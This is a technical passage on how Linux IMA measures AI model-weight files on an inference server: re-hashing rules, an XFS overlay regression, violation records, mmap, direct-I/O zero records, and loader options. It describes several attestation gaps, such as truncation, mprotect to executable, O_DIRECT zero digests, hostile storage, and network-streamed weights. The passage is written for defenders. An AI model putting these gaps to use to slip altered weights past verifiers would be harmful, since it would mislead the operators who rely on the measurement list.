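The commits came too late for Linux 7.2. Zohar (2026), in *[GIT PULL] integrity*, submitted the IMA changes for that version on 18 June, mainly post-quantum signatures and the removal of old records from kernel memory. The earliest version that can contain the commits is 7.3, which came out on 18 October, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. An automatic notice from pr-tracker-bot (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Smack patches for 7.3*, shows that other security changes for 7.3 reached the main source tree around 20 August. This timing is consistent with the commits being in 7.3 but doesn't prove it, and distributors also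 copy individual commits into older kernels. The reliable check is to stream a policy on the kernel in question, with both rules active, and search the list for the two names.

### Testing each kind of file

An administrator can check the policy by opening one file of each kind as user 990. IMA doesn't repeat a record it has already made, so the test works best shortly after a boot, before the server starts. The first two commands work at any time because they use a new file.

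```
date +%s%N | sudo tee /models/ima-test.txt > /dev/null
sudo -u '#990' cat /models/ima-test.txt > /dev/null
sudo -u '#990' head -c 1 /models/example-70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors > /dev/null
sudo -u '#990' head -c 1 /models/example-70b/tokenizer.json > /dev/null
sudo -u '#990' /usr/bin/python3 -c 'import sqlite3'
sudo tail -n 60 /sys/kernel/security/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements
```

The third command reads only one byte but takes noticeably longer than the fourth, because the kernel hashes the whole 4.7 GB shard when `head` opens it. The `sqlite3` module suits the fifth command because it consists of Python files and a compiled extension that needs a shared library.

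| File | Rule that should match | Expected in the list |
|---|---|---|
| `/models/ima-test.txt` | `fsuuid` of the model disk | Yes |
| First weight shard | `fsuuid` of the model disk | Yes |
| `tokenizer.json` | `fsuuid` of the model disk | Yes |
| `/usr/bin/python3` | `BPRM_CHECK` | Yes, perhaps under a name such as `python3.12` |
| `sqlite3/__init__.py` or its `.pyc` | `uid=990` | Yes |
| `_sqlite3….so` and `libsqlite3.so…` | `uid=990` at open, `MMAP_CHECK` at mapping | Yes, once each |
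| A new file on the log and cache disk | `dont_measure` | No |

The digest beside each path should match the `sha256sum` output for that file. To test `MMAP_CHECK` separately, the administrator can import a different compiled module as a third user whose reads outside the model disk match no rule. The list should then include the library but not the Python files.

If a record seems to be missing, it may be in the list under another name, because IMA records the file that a symbolic link points to. The download cache of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, names each weight file by its SHA-256 digest and puts a link with the familiar name in another directory, so a search for `safetensors` finds nothing. The record can be found by searching for the digest, which appears in the digest field and at the end of the path.

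## When is a weight file hashed, and when is it hashed again?

In the test above, `head` requests one byte of a 4.7 GB shard but has to wait while the kernel reads the whole file. A second `head` on the same shard normally returns at once, because IMA keeps a record that it has already measured the file. How long that record stays valid depends on the filesystem, on who has opened the file for writing since, and on the kernel version.

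### One shard, step by step

Suppose a worker process of the example server opens `model-00001-of-00030.safetensors` for reading. The steps below follow *ima_main.c* by Sailer and colleagues as of October 2025, when Linux 6.18 was in development.

1. The kernel finds the file and checks the process's permissions. Before it hands over a file descriptor, it calls `ima_file_check`, which passes the file to a function named `process_measurement`.
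2. `process_measurement` looks up the policy. For this shard the `fsuuid` rule matches, so the lookup returns the action "measure", register 10 and the template `ima-ng`.
3. The kernel finds the file's entry in the integrity cache, or creates one, and checks whether another process has the file open for writing.
4. It takes a lock that belongs to this one file. If the entry shows a valid measurement for register 10, the kernel releases the lock and the open returns.
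5. Otherwise it reads the file from the first byte to the last and computes the digest. It saves the digest in the cache entry, with a number that it can later use to tell whether the file has changed.
6. It adds the record to the measurement list, extends the register, marks the entry as measured and releases the lock. Only now does the worker get its file descriptor.

The weight file's digest is already in the TPM by the time a program can read any weights through the new descriptor, so a malicious loader can't read them first and suppress the record afterwards. IMA does nothing when the program reads from the descriptor, whether it reads one byte or the whole file.

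In step 5, the kernel uses the hash algorithm specified in the file's `security.ima` attribute, or the system default if the file has no such attribute. If a publisher signed the shards with SHA-512, the records will contain SHA-512 digests even on a machine whose default is SHA-256, so the verifier needs SHA-512 reference values.

A measure rule doesn't stop the open when measurement fails. If the kernel runs out of memory for the cache entry, or a disk error interrupts the hashing, `process_measurement` still returns success and the worker gets its descriptor, but the kernel adds nothing to the measurement list. After a disk error, the worker will probably hit the same bad block when it reads the file.

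### The integrity cache and a second worker

The integrity cache keeps a small entry in kernel memory for the inode of each file that IMA has handled. An inode is the kernel's object for a file, separate from the file's names. Two hard links to a shard share an inode, as do a file on the host and the same file bind-mounted into a container, so in either case the kernel hashes the file once. A copy has its own inode, so the kernel hashes it separately.

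Large models usually run on several GPUs with one worker process for each, and the workers often open the same shards in the same order. With eight workers, the first to reach the lock in step 4 holds it while the kernel hashes 4.7 GB, which takes seconds. The other seven wait in their open calls, then take the lock in turn, find the file marked as measured and continue without hashing it. The same happens with every later shard. Each shard has its own lock, so the kernel could hash several at once if the workers opened them in different orders.

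A waiting worker appears in `ps` in state `D` (uninterruptible sleep), and even `kill -9` has no effect until the worker gets the lock. A supervisor with a short start-up limit may mistakenly treat the delay as a crash. With a single 140 GB GGUF file instead of 30 shards, the wait can exceed 120 seconds, and many kernels then log a hung-task warning, which is harmless here.

### What makes the kernel hash a file again

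| Event | Does the next matching open hash the file again? |
|---|---|
| The last writer closes the file after changing it | Yes |
| The last writer closes it without changing it | No, if the filesystem supplies a usable change counter |
| Someone truncates it by path, without opening it | Since Linux 7.2; before that, no |
| `chmod`, `chown` or a rename | No |
| The kernel drops the inode from memory | Yes |
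| Unmounting the filesystem, or a reboot | Yes |
| Any open on a FUSE filesystem that the host's root mounted | Yes, every time |

On an ordinary disk filesystem, the kernel checks for changes when a writer closes the file, not when a reader opens it. When the last process with write access closes the file, the kernel compares the filesystem's change counter with the number it saved in step 5 and clears the "measured" mark if they differ. Because it saved that number before it started hashing, a write during hashing also counts as a change. Closing the file needs the same lock as hashing, so a program that closes a shard while the server is still opening it also has to wait.

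The counter also tracks changes to metadata such as timestamps. Running `touch` on a shard opens it for writing and updates its timestamps, so the kernel hashes the shard again at the next open and gets the same digest. This wastes time but normally adds no record.

On filesystems without a change counter, IMA used to measure each file only once and miss every later change, according to Hauer in *ima: Use i_version only when filesystem supports it*. With Hauer's change, the kernel treats a file on these filesystems as modified whenever the last writer closes it.

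All of this works only if the local kernel can detect the writer. If root writes to the disk's block device underneath the mounted filesystem, no process opens the shard for writing, and the mark stays. The source suggests a similar gap for network filesystems such as NFS. When another machine changes a shard on the file server, no local process closes the file after writing and triggers the comparison, so a kernel that still holds the inode would keep its old measurement.

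The `truncate` system call sets a file to a given length. It takes a path, so the kernel neither opens nor closes the file, which left a gap in IMA's measurements. *IMA & truncate* (González, 2014) quotes a message explaining that IMA recalculated the hash after `ftruncate`, which works on an open file, but not after `truncate`. Under the old behaviour, somebody with write access to a model server could cut a measured file short, and the next open would not produce a record. A safetensors loader would detect a shard of the wrong length, but a tokenizer that reads `merges.txt`, which has one rule per line, could load the shortened file without an error and split text differently than it did in training.

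Zohar's truncation commit of 4 August 2026 clears the cached state as soon as anyone requests a truncation, by either route. It counted as a bug fix, so it was merged into Linux 7.2 through *Merge tag 'integrity-v7.2-rc7'* (Zohar, 2026), while the policy-recording commits of the same day missed that release. Zohar also marked it for the stable series, so maintained older kernels may have it.

IMA keeps the cache only in memory, so a reboot clears it. When the kernel needs memory, it can also discard the inode of a file that nobody is using, along with its cache entry. If a server copies its weights to the GPUs and closes the files, the kernel may therefore have to hash some of the shards again when the server restarts a week later. An administrator can test this by stopping the server and writing `3` to `/proc/sys/vm/drop_caches`. Unmounting the disk also discards the entries, so if someone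 takes the disk out and edits a shard on another machine, the kernel won't rely on an old entry when the disk is mounted again.

A FUSE program can change its data without IMA detecting it, so if the host's root mounted the filesystem, IMA discards the old measurement at every open that matches a policy rule. Each of the eight workers in turn gets the lock, finds the mark cleared and hashes the shard from the beginning. A start that should involve 140 GB of hashing therefore involves 8 × 140 GB = 1.12 TB, and some of that data may be fetched over the network more than once. If an unprivileged user mounted the FUSE filesystem in a separate user namespace, then according to the source, IMA doesn't discard the measurement, which can remain after the data changes.

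Loading a new policy doesn't make the kernel measure files that are already open. If the server opens its shards before the rule for them is active, the kernel doesn't record them until something opens them again.

### Overlay filesystems

Most containers get their images through overlayfs, which gives each file its own inode and keeps the file's data in a backing file on a real disk. If a process in the container opens a file from the image for writing, overlayfs first copies it to a writable upper layer, and that copy becomes the backing file.

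IMA attaches its cache entry to the overlay's inode, so it needs a way to detect changes to the backing file. For a time the kernel re-evaluated overlay files at every access. Since Zohar's overlay commit, which dates from about Linux 6.7 and also went into older stable kernels, the kernel instead compares the backing file's change counter, inode number and device number with the saved values at each open. The counter alone isn't enough, because after a copy to the upper layer the new backing file could have the same counter value as the old one.

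This comparison is what broke on XFS, the default filesystem of Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

### The XFS regression

The change counter is called `i_version`. A filesystem that supports it is supposed to increase it whenever a file changes. A 2023 patch, *IMA: use vfs_getattr_nosec to get the i_version*, made IMA get the value from the filesystem through the general file-attribute interface instead of reading it directly from the inode.

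XFS's counter was never a good fit for this purpose. As the kernel developer Jeff Layton explains in an exchange with Lawler, XFS increases it at any change to its log, including updates to a file's last-access time, so reading a file could make it look modified. An alternative is the ctime, the time of a file's last change. On many filesystems it advances only once per tick of the kernel's timer, which is a few milliseconds, so two writes within one tick can leave the same ctime. Multigrain timestamps solve this because, according to Layton, they guarantee that a program that checks a file's attributes before and after a write gets two different times. XFS adopted them in Linux 6.13 and stopped reporting `i_version` to the rest of the kernel, although it still keeps the counter internally.

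Nobody adapted IMA to handle a missing change counter, so when XFS supplied none, IMA saved a zero. At the next open of an overlay file, IMA compared this zero with the nonzero counter in the backing file's inode and treated the file as changed. It then hashed the file again and saved another zero, which caused another hash at the following open.

Frederick Lawler, an engineer at Cloudflare, found the problem while testing Linux 6.18 and wrote to Layton on 11 December 2025. Layton (2025) quotes the report in *xfs/ima*. Lawler's test script builds a small XFS disk, puts an overlay on top of it, and runs the same program three times with a rule that should log it once. Linux 6.12 logs one event, but versions from 6.13 onwards log one for every run.

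Lawler's first patch, *ima: Fallback to a ctime guard without i_version updates* (2025), used the ctime where the counter was missing. An early version combined the ctime's seconds and nanoseconds into one number with an exclusive-or. Roberto Sassu, who also works on IMA, objected that two different times could then give the same number, and IMA would miss a change. For example, 1,000 seconds and 5 nanoseconds gives 1005, and so does 1,001 seconds and 4 nanoseconds. Later versions compared the full time.

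Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, doubted that such a large change was necessary or suitable for older kernels, since IMA did still detect real changes. Zohar also pointed out that the problem occurred on plain XFS too. When the last writer closed a file, the check found no counter and treated the file as modified, even if the writer had written nothing. Lawler couldn't reproduce this at first, but did on 6 February 2026. In Lawler's posted results, the plain XFS test logged three events and the overlay test logged four, instead of one each. With the ctime patch, each test logged one.

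The kernel nevertheless got a different fix. Zohar's patch still requests the counter through the general interface, but if the filesystem doesn't supply it, IMA reads `i_version` directly from the inode, as it did before 2023. If the filesystem doesn't support `i_version` at all, IMA treats the file as changed. Lawler reviewed and tested the patch, and the history of *ima_main.c* by Sailer and colleagues lists it for Linux 7.1, with a date of 8 March 2026. It too carries a request for inclusion in stable kernels.

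This was probably the sensible choice for a fix that has to work on old kernels, and it avoids relying on the ctime where that is still coarse. But it brings back the weakness that made XFS drop the counter, which is that XFS changes `i_version` on access-time updates. Layton had warned in the first discussion that a return to `i_version` would have to deal with this. On 7.1, an access-time update to the backing file can still cause an unnecessary hash. By default, Linux updates the access time of an unchanged file at most about once a day, and mounting the disk with `noatime` prevents these updates. Layton also expects that some filesystems may eventually drop `i_version` and derive a substitute from the ctime, in which case IMA's method would have to be reconsidered.

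The regression made IMA hash files too often, but never caused it to miss a change. The extra hashing matters a great deal for a model, though hardly at all for a copy of `/bin/date`.

### What this means for a 140 GB container image

Suppose an operator puts the example model's 30 shards into a container image, adds a rule that covers them, and starts the server with eight workers, each of which opens every shard once. That makes 240 opens of 4.7 GB each. The amount of data that the kernel hashes during this one start depends on where the shards are:

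| Location of the weights | Linux 6.12, or 7.1 and later | Linux 6.13 to 7.0 without the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bind mount from ext4 or XFS | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Image on ext4, through overlayfs | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Image on XFS, through overlayfs | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |
| FUSE mount made by the host's root | 1,120 GB | 1,120 GB |

Some loaders open each shard twice, once for the header and once for the data. This doubles the amount hashed to 2,240 GB in the two 1,120 GB cases and doesn't affect the others.

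An administrator can check for the regression from inside the container by timing two opens of the same shard, as a user whose reads the policy measures:

```
time head -c 1 /models/example-70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors > /dev/null
time head -c 1 /models/example-70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors > /dev/null
```

The second command should finish in milliseconds. If it takes seconds, the kernel is hashing the file at every open. This test is more reliable than checking the kernel version, since distributors may have copied the fix into an older kernel.

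Even a fixed kernel hashes more data when the weights are in a container image than when they are bind-mounted. Each container has its own overlay with its own inodes, so the kernel hashes 4 × 140 GB = 560 GB for four containers started from the same image, although the disk holds only one copy of the weights. When a container stops and its runtime unmounts the overlay, the cache entries disappear, and the kernel has to hash the weights again at the next start. With a bind mount, all four containers use the host filesystem's inodes, so the kernel hashes 140 GB in total. The cache entries also survive a container restart, unless the kernel needs the memory.

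Bind mounts from XFS can still have the problem on the affected kernels. If a loader opens a shard in read-write mode, the kernel clears the shard's mark each time the last such loader closes it, even though the loader wrote nothing. Read-only file permissions prevent this for an unprivileged user such as UID 990.

### Violations: a download that hasn't finished

The all-zero violation records described earlier arise in two situations, which the source calls `open_writers` and `ToMToU`, short for "time of measure, time of use".

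An `open_writers` violation occurs when a process opens a measured file for reading while another has it open for writing. Imagine that a script is downloading the seventh shard straight to its final name. After 3 GB of 4.7 GB have arrived, the server starts and opens the shard. The kernel adds a violation to the list and then hashes the 3 GB that are there. The loader finds that the file is shorter than its header requires and gives up. Later the download finishes, the script closes the file, and the kernel clears the "measured" mark. A supervisor restarts the server, which now opens a complete shard. The list contains three records for this file (with invented digests):

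```
10 0000…0000 ima-ng sha256:0000…0000 /models/example-70b/model-00007-of-00030.safetensors
10 5be2…91c7 ima-ng sha256:c03d…77aa /models/example-70b/model-00007-of-00030.safetensors
10 a94f…03e8 ima-ng sha256:61d8…f2b0 /models/example-70b/model-00007-of-00030.safetensors
```

The first entry is the violation, the second has the digest of the partial file, and only the third matches the publisher's digest. Some download tools reserve the file's full length at the start and fill in the pieces in any order. The partial file then has the right size, with zeros where data is missing, and a loader might accept it.

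A `ToMToU` violation is the reverse case. The server has the shard open for reading, the kernel has measured it, and then another process opens it for writing. This happens when an administrator updates a model in place, for instance with `cp new.safetensors old.safetensors` or `rsync --inplace`, while the server is still loading it. The server may read a mixture of old and new weights, and the list has only the old digest until something opens the file again. A server that maps its weights into memory counts as a reader until the mapping is removed, even if it has closed the descriptor. If the server has already closed and unmapped the file, the update causes no violation, and the kernel measures the new contents at the next open.

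One unfinished download can produce both violations if the download tool reopens the file for each piece. IMA records `open_writers` when the server opens the file while the tool has it open for writing, and `ToMToU` when the tool reopens the file for its next piece while the server still has it open. In the October 2025 source, IMA adds only one `open_writers` record until the last writer closes the file. After a `ToMToU` record, it doesn't add another until a new reader opens the file under a measure rule.

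A violation looks the same in the measurement list whichever of the two situations caused it. IMA records the cause only in the local audit log. The file `/sys/kernel/security/ima/violations` holds the number of violations since boot, which a deployment script can compare before and after a model update.

### Putting a model in place without violations

To avoid both violations, the operator should finish writing the files and close them before giving them the names that the server uses. Renaming works well because it doesn't open the file. The temporary directory has to be on the same filesystem as the destination. Otherwise `mv` copies the data, and the file appears under its final name while `mv` is still writing it.

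```
mkdir -p /models/.incoming/example-70b
# download all 40 files into this directory, then:
sync -f /models/.incoming
mv -T /models/.incoming/example-70b /models/example-70b
mount -o remount,ro /models
```

Renaming the whole directory makes the 40 files appear together, so a server can't start with new weights and an old tokenizer. Each new version should get its own directory. A server that still has the old shards open keeps reading the old inodes, and the kernel measures the new files when a process first opens them.

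The last command makes the filesystem read-only. It fails with a "busy" error if any process still has a file open for writing, so it also checks that the download has ended. Afterwards, no loader can open a shard in read-write mode by accident. Root can make the filesystem writable again, so this protects against mistakes more than against an intruder.

Most operators also compare the files with the publisher's checksums, and it is best to do this after the rename. `sha256sum` opens each file for reading, which matches the `fsuuid` rule on the example server. If the operator runs it in the temporary directory, the kernel records the shards under `/models/.incoming`. The "measured" mark stays with the inode through the rename, so the kernel adds nothing when the server opens the shards under their final names. The digests are correct, but anyone who searches the list for `/models/example-70b`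 won't find them. If the operator runs the check after the rename and before starting the server, the records have the right paths, and the server can usually open its shards without waiting for the kernel to hash them.

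## Are weights measured when they are memory-mapped or streamed?

IMA records memory-mapped weights because a program must open a file before mapping it, and the kernel hashes the file when it is opened. A stack trace from kernel 6.19.12, in the Linux kernel history, shows the call to `ima_file_check` inside `path_openat`, the function that opens files for user space. The measurement list is the same whether the program then uses `read`, a mapping or the newer asynchronous interface `io_uring`. But IMA does not record weights that reach the server without an open file, and it can record zeros in place of the digest for weights that a loader opens for direct I/O.

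### How a mapping works, and why loaders use one

When a program maps a file with the `mmap` system call, the kernel reserves a range of the program's addresses for the file's contents but usually doesn't read the file yet. The kernel manages memory in pages, normally of 4,096 bytes, so a 4.7 GB shard has about 1.15 million of them. When the program first accesses an address in a page, the processor raises a page fault. The kernel then reads that page, and usually some neighbouring ones, from disk into the page cache, where it keeps recently used file data, and the program resumes.

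This suits the safetensors format, since a loader can use the header to go directly to the bytes it needs. On the example server with eight GPUs, each worker can read only the eighth or so of most arrays that it needs, and all eight workers share one copy of each page in the cache. When llama.cpp runs a model on the CPU, it calculates directly from the mapped GGUF file without making a second copy. If a server restarts soon after stopping, most of the pages may still be in memory.

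IMA removes part of this advantage at the first open, because the kernel hashes the whole shard, including any pages no worker will touch.

### The PROT_EXEC condition

A program that calls `mmap` states what it wants to do with the memory: read it (`PROT_READ`), write to it (`PROT_WRITE`) or run it as code (`PROT_EXEC`). The function behind the `MMAP_CHECK` hook, `ima_file_mmap`, looks only at the last of these. In outline, the version by Sailer and colleagues does this:

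```
no file behind the mapping        -> return 0
program requested PROT_EXEC       -> apply the MMAP_CHECK_REQPROT rules
kernel will apply PROT_EXEC       -> apply the MMAP_CHECK rules
anything else                     -> return 0
```

For a mapping without `PROT_EXEC`, the function returns success without consulting the policy, so no rule can change this. The function performs the same checks in the source of November 2024 (Sailer and colleagues) and in a copy from June 2026, and no IMA commit between 27 April and 4 August 2026 changes them. This description should therefore hold for Linux 6.12 to 7.2.

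| Mapping | Protection | Does `MMAP_CHECK` apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A GGUF file in llama.cpp | Read | No |
| A safetensors shard in PyTorch | Read and write, private | No |
| The code in `libtorch_cpu.so` | Read and execute | Yes |
| Memory with no file behind it | Any | No |

The mapping in the second row is private, so the program's changes go to its own copy of the page and never reach the file. PyTorch can therefore open the shard read-only and still treat the array as writable memory.

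The exception is a process for which the kernel makes every readable mapping executable, as it does for some old binaries. Sassu points out that a program can also request this by setting the `READ_IMPLIES_EXEC` flag with the `personality` system call. From Linux 6.3 on, a shard that such a program maps matches an `MMAP_CHECK` rule. Model servers have no reason to set the flag, and a policy shouldn't depend on it.

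### The same program under two policies

Suppose user 990 runs this short program after a reboot:

```
import mmap
open("/models/example-70b/tokenizer.json", "rb").read()
f = open("/models/example-70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors", "rb")
weights = mmap.mmap(f.fileno(), 0, prot=mmap.PROT_READ)
print(weights[1_000_000])
```

The first policy has one rule:

```
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
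```

Leaving out the other programs on the machine, the list contains something like this (with invented digests):

```
10 41d0…9a3c ima-ng sha256:e7b2…05fd boot_aggregate
10 d915…7e28 ima-ng sha256:30cc…b41a /usr/bin/python3.12
10 6fa3…c0d7 ima-ng sha256:8d1e…f962 /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/ld-linux-x86-64.so.2
10 09b8…54e1 ima-ng sha256:a276…1c3b /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libc.so.6
```

The program read the tokenizer and mapped 4.7 GB of weights, but neither file is on the measurement list. A full model server would add PyTorch's and the GPU vendor's libraries to the list, so someone who didn't search it for `/models` could think it was thorough.

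The second policy also has one rule:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6
```

This time the list is:

```
10 41d0…9a3c ima-ng sha256:e7b2…05fd boot_aggregate
10 f27a…88b6 ima-ng sha256:5c90…d3e4 /models/example-70b/tokenizer.json
10 7c1e…d04b ima-ng sha256:94af…2e61 /models/example-70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
```

The kernel adds the last record when the program runs its third line, before the mapping exists. It would add the same record even if the program stopped there and never used the weights. Under this policy alone, the kernel doesn't record the interpreter and libraries, so the worked policy has both kinds of rule.

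### Pages that the kernel reads after hashing

The kernel hashes a shard by reading it through the page cache. If the machine has enough free memory, the pages that the server later maps are the same ones that the kernel hashed, but with large models it often doesn't have enough. For example, suppose a machine with 64 GB of memory runs the example model from a single 140 GB GGUF file. By the time the kernel has hashed the last byte, it must have dropped at least 76 GB of the file from the cache. The server's first pass through the weights reads those pages back from disk, and each later pass drops and fetches pages again. IMA doesn't hash any of these reads.

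This does no harm if the disk returns the data written to it. It is a risk when someone controls the storage beneath the filesystem, such as the host that supplies a virtual machine's disk, or a root user who writes directly to the block device. A hostile host could return the genuine shard while IMA hashes it and an altered block an hour later. The measurement list would still contain the publisher's digest, and no process inside the virtual machine would have opened the file for writing.

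A loader that uses `read` also fetches data after the hash, so it has the same gap until loading finishes. With a mapping, the gap can last for weeks. vLLM normally copies the arrays to the GPUs and then drops its mappings, after which it no longer depends on the disk. llama.cpp keeps using the mapping for whatever part of the model stays on the CPU. With `--mlock`, it requests that the kernel keep those pages in memory so they can't be replaced later, but some may have been read from disk a second time before the lock took effect. Closing the gap completely requires the filesystem to check each block as it reads it, as fs-verity does.

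### Why a live mapping still counts as a reader

A server that closes its descriptor after `mmap` still counts as a reader, so a later writer causes a violation. The kernel keeps a count of readers for each inode. Goldstein's *locks* shows that the kernel raises this count when a process opens the file read-only and lowers it in `__fput`, which runs when nothing refers to the open file any longer. The mapping holds its own reference, so the count stays up after the descriptor is closed, until the server unmaps the file or exits. An administrator can confirm this with the test file from earlier, while `/models` is writable. The test program needs Python 3.13 or later for the `trackfd=False` option. Without it, Python's `mmap` module keeps a duplicate descriptor open, which invalidates the test.

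```
sudo cat /sys/kernel/security/ima/violations
sudo -u '#990' python3 -c '
import mmap, time
f = open("/models/ima-test.txt", "rb")
m = mmap.mmap(f.fileno(), 0, prot=mmap.PROT_READ, trackfd=False)
f.close()
time.sleep(30)' &
sleep 2
echo changed | sudo tee -a /models/ima-test.txt > /dev/null
sudo cat /sys/kernel/security/ima/violations
```

The second number should be one higher than the first. The November 2024 source code lacks the later limit on repeated violations, so each further writer adds another violation while the mapping exists.

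The reader count includes only files opened read-only. NumPy's `memmap` opens files in read-write mode by default, so the kernel treats the server as a writer. If another process later changes the shard, IMA records no violation because the reader count is zero. When that process closes the file, it isn't the last writer, because the server's mapping still holds the file open for writing. The kernel therefore skips the comparison that would have cleared the "measured" mark. The next read-only open produces an `open_writers` violation, but the kernel doesn't hash the altered shard. Making the files or their mount read-only prevents this.

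### Data that becomes code: mprotect

A program can map a file as data, which `MMAP_CHECK` ignores, and then use the `mprotect` system call to add `PROT_EXEC` to the mapped memory. An intruder could use this to hide machine code in a file that looks like a weight shard.

IMA can't hash the file at that moment. As a comment by Sailer and colleagues explains, the kernel already holds the lock on the process's memory map, and hashing would then need the inode's lock. Other code takes the two locks in the opposite order, so two processes could each wait forever for the other. IMA can only permit the change or refuse it, and the outcome depends on the policy:

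- If the policy has no appraise rules at all, as on the example server, the function returns immediately. The change succeeds and leaves no trace, even in the audit log.
- If the policy has appraise rules but the file matches only a measure rule for `MMAP_CHECK`, the kernel writes a `failed-mprotect` message to the audit log and still permits the change.
- If the file matches an appraise rule for `MMAP_CHECK`, the kernel refuses with "Operation not permitted".

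The example policy still records the file when the server opens it, but the verifier can't tell from the record whether a process ran the file's contents.

For the model filesystem there is an easy way to rule this out, because nobody should run code from a weight file:

```
mount -o remount,ro,noexec /models
```

On a filesystem with the `noexec` option, the kernel won't create executable mappings or make existing data mappings executable. Python source in the model directory still works, since the interpreter only reads it. An appraise rule with `func=MMAP_CHECK` and the filesystem's UUID has a similar effect, and the operator doesn't have to sign the shards, because ordinary opens don't match the rule. Applying such a rule to the system disk is much more work, because every library the server maps would need a valid hash or signature for the server to start.

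### Which loader options leave a record

Memory-mapping is the usual default, but both vLLM and llama.cpp have options that replace it. The option names below date from early 2026 and change between releases, so the `--help` output of an installed version is a better guide.

| Program and option | How the weights reach memory | Record of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with safetensors, default | Mapping | File hash |
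| vLLM, `--safetensors-load-strategy eager` | Ordinary read of each whole file | File hash |
| vLLM, `--load-format fastsafetensors` | From disk to GPU, where the hardware permits | File hash or zeros |
| vLLM, `--load-format runai_streamer`, `s3://` address | From the network into memory | None |
| vLLM, `--load-format dummy` | Random numbers, for speed tests | None |
| llama.cpp, default | Mapping | File hash |
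| llama.cpp, `--no-mmap` | Ordinary reads | File hash |
| llama.cpp, `--direct-io` | Direct I/O | File hash or zeros |

Whether the safetensors library opens the weight file itself depends on which function the program calls. `safe_open` and `load_file` take a path and open the file, which IMA can detect, while `safetensors.torch.load` takes bytes that the program has already obtained from any source.

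### Direct I/O and records full of zeros

A program that opens a file with the `O_DIRECT` flag asks the kernel to bypass the page cache and transfer data directly between the disk and the program's memory. Loaders use it because they read weights only once, and caching 140 GB of weights would push out more useful data.

IMA doesn't hash a file that a process opens this way. In Linux 6.18.5, the hashing function by Zohar and Hall checks for the flag first and returns an error before reading a byte. Its caller, which Zohar, in *ima_api.c*, provides, has already filled the space for the digest with zeros. The kernel reports most hashing errors and adds no record, but it treats this one as an exception and continues with the zeros:

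```
10 b83e…6d15 ima-ng sha256:0000…0000 /models/example-70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
```

Zohar (2017), in *[PATCH v6 3/6] ima*, proposed this behaviour so that every file that matches a measure rule would appear on the list, including files that the kernel can't hash. The line resembles a violation, but its template digest is an ordinary hash of the zeros and the path, so a verifier must extend its register with that value and not with all ones.

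IMA does not hash these files because of an old locking problem. When IMA read a file that a process had opened with `O_DIRECT`, the kernel deadlocked trying to take a lock it already held. Zohar describes three attempted fixes in the commit that introduced the `permit_directio` option. The third solved the deadlock but failed in the hook that runs when a process closes the file. The developers decided to let the policy permit or deny access to such files instead of hashing them.

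Under an appraise rule, the kernel refuses an `O_DIRECT` open that it can't check. The `permit_directio` option allows the open without checking the file's contents or producing a digest. Adding the option to a measure rule changes nothing, because measure rules never refuse an open.

After IMA logs a zero record for a shard, the file at that path could change any number of times without adding to the measurement list, as long as every reader uses direct I/O. The record's template digest depends only on the path, the algorithm's name and a fixed number of zeros. If someone replaces the shard and the server opens the new one with `O_DIRECT`, the new record would be identical to the first, and IMA leaves out duplicates. A verifier should therefore treat the contents as unknown from the first zero record on.

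The order of opens matters. After a direct open, the kernel doesn't mark the file as measured, so the next ordinary open hashes it and adds a second record with the real digest. If the ordinary open comes first, the file already has its mark, and a direct open adds nothing as long as the mark is valid. Loaders often benefit from this by accident. llama.cpp, for example, parses a file's metadata through an ordinary open before it opens the file again for the weights, so `--direct-io` normally leaves a correct digest. An operator can get the same result for any loader by opening every shard before the server starts:

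```
for f in /models/example-70b/*.safetensors; do
  sudo -u '#990' head -c 1 "$f" > /dev/null
done
```

The mark disappears if the kernel drops the inode before the server opens the shard. A helper process that keeps an ordinary descriptor open for each shard prevents this, and it also turns any later write into a violation. The operator could instead switch direct I/O off. A loader's maintainer could also have it open the shard normally and set `O_DIRECT` afterwards with `fcntl`. IMA has no hook in `fcntl`, so the kernel hashes the file at the open and the loader still gets its direct reads.

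A rule with `digest_type=verity` also avoids the problem. According to *ima_api.c* from about Linux 6.12, the kernel then uses the filesystem's stored digest and doesn't call the function that checks for `O_DIRECT`.

The file that contains the check has changed since 6.18.5, because Linux 7.1 removed asynchronous hashing, as the Linux kernel merge history notes. On 7.1 and later, it is worth confirming the behaviour with a new file:

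```
date +%s%N | sudo tee /models/direct-test.txt > /dev/null
sudo -u '#990' dd if=/models/direct-test.txt of=/dev/null bs=4096 iflag=direct
sudo grep direct-test /sys/kernel/security/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements
```

On a server already in use, you can search the audit log with `ausearch -m INTEGRITY_DATA` to see whether direct opens have prevented hashing. The kernel logs each open that does with the cause `failed(directio)`.

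### From the disk straight to the GPU

NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage lets a disk controller write directly into GPU memory, bypassing main memory. The fastsafetensors library uses it to load shards, and vLLM can use fastsafetensors. Programs have traditionally opened files for GPUDirect with `O_DIRECT`, and the discussion of zeros above applies to files opened that way. When the hardware or filesystem doesn't support direct transfers, the library falls back to ordinary reads.

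If the operator makes sure that an ordinary open comes first and that the list has the right digests, the kernel reads all 140 GB of weights through main memory to hash them, and the GPUs then read the same 140 GB from the disk again. This loses most of the time GPUDirect was supposed to save, at least on the first start after a boot.

The evidence is also somewhat weaker with GPUDirect than with a mapping, where the server uses at least some of the pages that the kernel hashed. Every byte that GPUDirect loads into the GPUs comes from a second read of the disk, so the digest matches the weights in use only if the disk returned the same data both times. This is a reasonable assumption on a physical server with a local disk, but loading through the page cache is safer if another party supplies the disk.

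### Weights that arrive over the network

The Run:ai Model Streamer, which vLLM uses for `s3://` addresses, requests many parts of a safetensors file from object storage at once and puts them into memory buffers. No weight file exists on the server. The data arrives through network sockets, which IMA ignores because they aren't regular files.

The list still contains the interpreter, the streamer's library and the Python source. It may also contain the configuration and the tokenizer, because vLLM first copies these small files to a local directory. Some versions have used a temporary directory and others a directory in vLLM's cache. On the example server, that cache could easily be on the disk the policy excludes. A verifier would then see a complete record of the software but nothing about the model, including its weights and tokenizer. The operator should point vLLM to a measured disk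 for these files.

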